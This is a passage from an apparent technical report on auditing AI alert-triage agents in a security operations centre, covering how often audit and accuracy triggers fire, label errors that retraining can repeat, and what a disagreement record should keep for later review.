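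How often the safety trigger fires depends on how many closures people check. If 1% of closures are attacks, a sample of 50 has only a 39% chance of setting it off. A SOC that checks more closures will trigger more rewrites with the same agent, so the number of triggers isn't a good measure of quality.

The timeliness trigger will almost never detect missed attacks when attacks are rare. If 1% of alerts are attacks and the agent starts to miss all of them, its accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. Suppose a SOC measures accuracy on 100 labelled alerts a day and the average is 90%. One standard deviation is then three points, so the trigger fires only when accuracy drops by more than six points. Chance alone would still set it off about eight times a year. The trigger is better suited to detecting a flood of false escalations, like those that followed the new software in the NTLM-Hash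 test.

Retraining can also repeat the mistake that triggered it. REFINE takes its labels from the SOC's recent dispositions. If an audit finds a missed attack but nobody corrects the original "benign" entry, the next version may learn from that entry. The attack may also be too old to fall within the period REFINE uses for its new set. The SOC therefore has to correct the label and make sure the new set includes the case.

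### What the record has to contain

All of this requires a record that someone can still use months later. The investigation ledger in AIDA, by Tsegai and colleagues, is a useful model. Agents can add entries but can't change earlier ones, and the ledger keeps the evidence from each search, the proposed decision and the objections to it. A SOC's record of a disagreement needs more information than this.

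| What to record | Why the SOC needs it later |
|---|---|
| Both verdicts, their times, and whether either side had seen the other's | To count errors in each direction and judge whether the verdicts were independent |
| The versions of the model and its instructions | To keep the error rates of different versions apart |
| All searches, including those that found nothing, with copies of the important logs | To let a reviewer repeat the work after the original logs expire |
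| What the SOC knew about the machine and its user at the time | To judge the alert by the facts that applied then |
| The fact that decided each verdict | To find other closures that relied on the same fact |
| The action taken and the rule behind it | To separate a wrong verdict from a poor decision rule |
| The alert's chance of selection for the audit | To calculate the weights |
| Later findings, with their source and date | To correct the label and notify whoever trains the model |

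An analyst's written reason is not enough without the evidence. In the exercise by Moosmann and colleagues, most of the explanations analysts gave failed to identify the actual cause. One of the cases also shows why the record should preserve facts about machines. A scheduled security scan from an internal server had raised 15 alerts. The case was easy to resolve for anyone who looked up the server's role in the register of machines, but without that information the scan looked like an intruder searching the network. If the organisation retired the server and deleted its entry, a reviewer six months later could mistake a correct closure for a missed attack.

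The SOC should record later findings as new entries and keep the original label visible. When an investigation shows that a closed alert was an attack, the SOC can then see which model versions were trained on the wrong label and which automatic closures resulted from it.
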